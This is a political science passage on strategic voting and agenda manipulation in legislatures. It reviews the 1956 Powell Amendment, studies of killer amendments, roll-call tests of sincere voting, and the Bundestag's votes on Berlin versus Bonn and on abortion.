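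In an earlier version of the study, Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) made each proposal attractive to exactly one member. No proposal could pass on self-interest alone, so members had to support each other, but they could not make binding deals. The chair could choose only the order of the votes. Members made their decisions anonymously, which kept them from voting to build a reputation.

Members traded votes, and the trades favoured proposals that came up early. The order matters because a member whose proposal comes first can attract support from others who hope she will return the favour. By the time the last proposal comes up, its supporter has nothing left to offer and must rely on gratitude.

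Chairs used the order to benefit themselves, but other members still traded votes with them. Members punished chairs only weakly because chairs returned favours more often than others did. A chair who takes the best place in the order may therefore keep her colleagues' cooperation by reliably returning favours afterwards. This advantage comes from reciprocity and does not require a majority cycle.

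Voters in Fischbacher and Schudy's committees, and in Eckel and Holt's, faced proposals that were fixed in advance. These experiments therefore don't test what happens when the agenda setter chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote, which is when she has the most power in theory. The theory also assumes more foresight from voters in that case, because they have to predict which proposals she will make as well as how everyone will vote on them.

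### The Powell Amendment

The most disputed case of strategic voting in a legislature took place in 1956, when the US House of Representatives was considering a bill to help pay for school construction. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from Harlem, proposed an amendment to bar racial discrimination in schools that received the money. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194.

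Members could choose among the plain bill, the amended bill, and the status quo of no general federal aid. The political scientist William Riker argued that a majority wanted school aid and that the amendment defeated it. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* (Finocchiaro and Jenkins, 2006) sets out what such a "killer amendment" requires. A majority must prefer the plain bill to the status quo, the amended bill must defeat the plain bill, and the status quo must then defeat the amended bill.

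If each of these majorities reflects members' real preferences, they form a cycle. A simplified version of the 1956 vote has three groups, any two of which make a majority:

- Southern Democrats: plain bill, status quo, amended bill
- Northern Democrats: amended bill, plain bill, status quo
- Opponents of federal aid: status quo, amended bill, plain bill

Northern Democrats and opponents of aid pass the amendment, and then southern Democrats and opponents of aid defeat the bill. The northern Democrats get their worst result. They could have had their second choice by voting against the amendment, but that would have meant voting against desegregation.

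Arthur Denzau, Riker and Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1985 that a member who votes against an amendment her constituents want, in order to save a bill they also want, has to explain why. If she doubts they will understand or believe her, she may vote sincerely for the amendment even though she knows it will kill the bill. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, all five killer amendments that earlier scholars had identified, from the Wilmot Proviso of the 1840s to Powell's, concerned race, an issue on which constituents could easily follow a single vote.

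Riker also considered an explanation without a cycle, in which the opponents of aid dislike the amended bill most. The plain bill is then a Condorcet winner, because southern Democrats and opponents of aid prefer it to the amended bill, and all the Democrats prefer it to the status quo. Opponents can still defeat it by voting for the amendment against their own preference, if northern Democrats vote sincerely. The opponents then vote against the amended bill and keep the status quo.

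### Did the plain bill have a majority?

Both of Riker's explanations assume that the unamended bill would have passed. The House never voted on that version in 1956, so nobody can check this directly. Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers in 1990, John Gilmour in 2001 and Gerry Mackie in 2003 all questioned whether most southern Democrats had supported it. If most hadn't, the bill might have failed even without the amendment.

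Of the 418 members who voted on the amended bill, 194 supported it, 16 short of a majority. For the plain bill to pass with the same members voting, as Riker's argument requires, it would have had to gain at least 16 more supporters among the southern Democrats and others than it lost among those who insisted on desegregation.

Later votes point in different directions. Clinton and Meirowitz (2003), in *Integrating Voting Theory and Roll Call Analysis*, review what happened to school aid over three successive Houses:

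| House | Powell-type amendment | What happened to the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 84th (vote in 1956) | adopted | defeated, 224 to 194 |
| 85th (vote in 1957) | not added | killed, 208 to 203 |
| 86th (1959–61) | adopted | passed, 206 to 189 |

The 1957 vote supports the sceptics, since a bill without the amendment also failed. But voters had elected a new House since 1956, and three members changing sides would have reversed the result. The next House's vote shows that a desegregation amendment did not always defeat a bill. Neither vote shows what the members of 1956 would have done.

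The best evidence on that question comes from the party whips, who ask members how they intend to vote. C. Lawrence Evans and colleagues found counts that the whips took before an expected vote on the unamended bill. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that these counts listed enough southern Democrats as supporting the bill, or leaning towards it, for it to pass easily. Evans and colleagues concluded that there had been a cycle and that the amendment had killed the bill.

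Members may tell a whip what he wants to hear, especially about a vote they expect never to take place. The whip counts are still stronger evidence than a vote in a different House, because they cover the same members and the same bill. They make it more likely than not that a majority favored the plain bill, as Riker claimed. They are weaker evidence for the cycle, because they don't show whether the opponents of aid really preferred the amended bill to the plain one.

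If a majority preferred the plain bill to no bill, at least one of them must have voted for the amendment and so helped to defeat the bill. The amendment passed with a majority of those voting, and any two majorities of the same House have at least one member in common.

This may not have been a mistake. Krehbiel and Rivers treated the vote as a game in which members are unsure of each other's preferences. Suppose a northern Democrat values the amended bill at 1, the plain bill at 0.8 and no bill at 0. If she thinks the plain bill would pass with probability 0.75, opposing the amendment is worth 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 to her. She should support the amendment if she thinks the amended bill has more than a 60 per cent chance of passing. A member who voted for the amendment on this basis was looking ahead to the final vote, even though the bill was then defeated.

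### A statistical test of what members expected

Clinton and Meirowitz tested whether members expected the amendment to kill the bill when they voted on it. Their model places members and possible results on a two-dimensional map, where one dimension corresponds roughly to left and right and the other to civil rights. If members did expect the amendment to kill the bill, a vote for it was in effect a vote for no school aid, so "amendment adopted" and "no aid" should have the same position on the map.

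The estimates use 173,598 votes by 583 members of the three Houses. Clinton and Meirowitz allowed for Republicans, southern Democrats and other Democrats to see the amendment differently. They compared a model that forced the two positions to coincide with one that let them differ. The second fitted the votes much better, even after a penalty for its additional parameters. The positions did not coincide for any group. They were closest for Republicans, which fits James Enelow's earlier suggestion that Republicans were the ones voting strategically. Clinton and Meirowitz found no strong evidence in the votes that members expected the amendment to kill the bill.

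The test assumes that members' preferences stayed the same over the three Houses, and the positions for both groups of Democrats were imprecise. A more basic problem is that the test measures how members voted, which doesn't show what they expected to happen. A northern Democrat who knew that the amendment would defeat the bill but voted for it to satisfy her constituents would look the same as one who expected the amended bill to pass. The result is therefore evidence against widespread strategic voting, but not against Denzau, Riker and Shepsle's explanation of why supporters of the bill voted sincerely.

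### Enelow and Koehler's method

Most studies of strategic voting in Congress follow a method that Enelow and David Koehler introduced in 1980, using the Panama Canal treaties and a bill on picketing at building sites. As Clinton and Meirowitz describe it, the researcher draws the voting tree, lists every possible ranking of the alternatives, and works out how a member with each ranking would vote if she were sincere and if she looked ahead. The researcher then uses other information, such as interest group ratings, to assign a ranking to each member, and compares the predictions with the recorded votes.

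The following table does this for the Powell Amendment. The column for members who look ahead is based on the assumptions that the unamended bill would have passed and that everyone expected the amended bill to fail, so a vote for the amendment was a vote for the status quo.

| Member's ranking | Amendment, if sincere | Amendment, if looking ahead | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain, amended, status quo | no | no | yes |
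| plain, status quo, amended | no | no | no |
| amended, plain, status quo | yes | no | yes |
| amended, status quo, plain | yes | yes | yes |
| status quo, plain, amended | no | yes | no |
| status quo, amended, plain | yes | yes | no |

The two theories differ for only two of the six rankings, so the researcher has to find members who hold one of those two. The votes alone can't identify them, because each of the four possible pairs of votes fits both a sincere member and a strategic one. For example, a member who supported the amendment and then opposed the bill may have been a sincere voter with the last ranking or a strategic voter with the ranking above it.

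Any conclusion therefore depends on the outside information about preferences. Interest groups usually base their ratings on earlier votes, so the ratings are misleading if members cast some of those votes strategically. Researchers also need to know whether the second choice of a member who opposed school aid was the plain bill or the amended one, and a rating on a scale from liberal to conservative doesn't show this.

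Scholars have cited Craig Volden's study of 1989 House votes on the minimum wage for different findings. Clinton and Meirowitz list it among articles that suggest strategic voting occurs, while Kleiner and Moldovanu cite it as one of the systematic studies that found strategic voting to be rare. The two descriptions are compatible if strategic voting occurs but is uncommon.

### How often do killer amendments succeed?

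Famous cases are poor evidence of how often manipulation occurs, because scholars came across them by chance. Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched all recorded votes in the House from 1953 to 2004 for bills that members had amended and then defeated. They kept the cases in which the votes on the amendment and the final bill divided members along different lines, because if the same issue divided members both times, the amendment had probably just made the bill stronger or weaker. They then read the history of the remaining cases.

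Five amendments appeared to be true killer amendments, or about one a decade, and four of them were new to the literature. The search relied on a map of members' positions that assumes sincere voting, and Finocchiaro and Jenkins expected strategic votes to show up as departures from it. This works only if strategic votes are too few to distort the map.

The low number also leaves out attempts that failed. A bill's supporters may see the danger and vote against the amendment, so the record contains no defeat of the bill. Leaders may also block the amendment from being proposed, as Senate majority leaders do by filling the amendment tree. Killer amendments could therefore influence which bills leaders bring to the floor even if they rarely succeed.

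### Insincere votes under the successive procedure

Strategic voting should be easier to detect under the successive procedure, because it can take only one form. A member never gains by voting against her favourite among the remaining proposals, since if it fails she can only get something she likes less. The only insincere vote that can help her is an early yes, for a proposal she likes less than one still to come.

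Insincere voting can therefore change the result only by passing a proposal that sincere members would have rejected. To check for this, a researcher can subtract the votes of members who preferred a later proposal from the winning proposal's total. If no majority remains, insincere votes decided the result. Parties often reveal their favourites by moving proposals of their own, so a researcher can identify an insincere vote when a party supports a rival's proposal while its own has yet to be voted on.

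In *Insincere voting under the successive procedure*, Rasch develops a simple method for finding successful insincere voting and applies it to a national parliament that uses the procedure consistently. He reports that such voting was very rare.

He does not conclude that the politicians were naive. They may have manoeuvred earlier, for instance when they designed the agenda. A party that expects its favourite to lose can also draft a compromise and move that instead. It then votes for its own proposal, and the record shows nothing unusual. Austen-Smith's result implies that strategic votes can look sincere when members have chosen the proposals with the outcome in mind.

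Kleiner and Moldovanu suggest a different reason for the rarity of strategic voting. If a parliament votes on extreme proposals first and members' preferences are single-peaked, nobody gains by voting insincerely. They point out that where scholars had documented strategic voting, the agenda did not meet their conditions. The Powell Amendment illustrates this if one places the status quo, the plain bill and the amended bill on a line in that order. The first vote grouped the amended bill with the status quo and skipped the plain bill between them, which gave opponents of any aid a reason to support the amended bill, the more far-reaching version.

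Party discipline could produce the same record, since members who follow instructions cannot act on their own calculations. A parliament therefore can't tell from a low number of insincere votes whether its agenda is safe, its parties settle matters beforehand, or its members fail to look ahead.

### Berlin or Bonn

In June 1991 the Bundestag, the German parliament, had to decide where it and the government of the newly united country should sit. It chose Berlin, using the successive procedure to decide among four proposals, some of which would have divided the institutions between Berlin and Bonn.

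In the last vote, a direct choice between the two cities, Berlin beat Bonn by 338 votes to 320. This result is hard to reconcile with Kleiner and Moldovanu's description of Bonn as the likely Condorcet winner, which would make the decision a prominent failure of the procedure. A Condorcet winner would have won that vote if members had voted sincerely, and nobody can gain by voting insincerely in a final vote. Bonn could have been the Condorcet winner only if some members voted against their own preference anyway, for example to please their party or their constituents.

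Wolfgang Leininger and Franz Urban Pappi both studied the decision soon afterwards. According to Kleiner and Moldovanu, they reconstructed members' preferences from the recorded votes by assuming that everyone had voted sincerely, and then simulated the outcome under other procedures. Such simulations can show how much the choice of procedure mattered only if that assumption is right. If some members approved a compromise because they feared that the rival city would otherwise win, the simulations would start from preferences that wrongly ranked the compromise above those members' favourite city.

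### Testing sincerity without assuming it

This problem is especially clear under the successive procedure, where no voting record can show that a member was insincere unless we make further assumptions. With eight proposals, a member can vote up to seven times, which allows 2⁷ = 128 patterns of yes and no. Each pattern is consistent with sincere voting under some ranking of the proposals. To construct that ranking, we start with the last proposal and work back, placing each earlier one at the top of the ranking so far if the member voted yes and below at least one later proposal if she voted no.

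Kleiner and Moldovanu add the assumption that members' preferences are single-peaked on a tree of ideas, which makes some voting patterns impossible. They choose the trees that account for the most voting records from among those under which the parliament's agenda meets their convexity condition. If the theory is wrong, even the best tree should leave many records unexplained.

One of Kleiner and Moldovanu's cases is the Bundestag's 1992 decision on abortion. Members had eight bills, which differed in too many ways to be ordered along a single line. The parties let members vote freely, and more than 600 took part. Kleiner and Moldovanu judge that the agenda was apparently well designed and use their theory to explain why. This is a less independent test of their theory than an advance prediction would be, because they used the votes to help select the voting tree that explains those votes.

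Their other case, the British parliament's votes on leaving the European Union, fits less well. The main division ran from a "hard" Brexit to a soft one or none, but some proposals were hard to compare on that scale. The government used an unusual agenda, and many members whose votes were decisive ignored their party's instructions. Prime Minister Theresa May's strategic calculations failed, and she later had to resign. Kleiner and Moldovanu think explaining this case may require dropping their convexity condition and considering what each proposal meant politically.

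Without outside evidence, researchers can't separate what members wanted from what they expected. James Heckman and James Snyder made a similar point about Congress in 1996, arguing that votes alone do not identify members' preferences when neither those preferences nor the relevant features of the proposals are observable. Whip counts can help, and so can a second vote on the original bill. In the 1870s, the House defeated a bill to fund the College of William and Mary after adding an amendment about race, and two months later it voted on the bill in its original form. Finocchiaro and Jenkins note that the second vote provided a comparison that most other cases lack.

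Letters and memoirs are another source, but they can conflict with the votes. Thomas Jefferson wrote that Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had struck a bargain at his dinner table in June 1790. Southern members would let the federal government take over the states' war debts, and the capital would move to the Potomac. If members knew of the bargain, they should have treated the early July vote on the capital as the first step towards the whole package. Clinton and Meirowitz find that the votes don't support this. But a bargain that depended on a few members changing sides could have succeeded without most of the House knowing, and estimates based on everyone's votes might then miss it.
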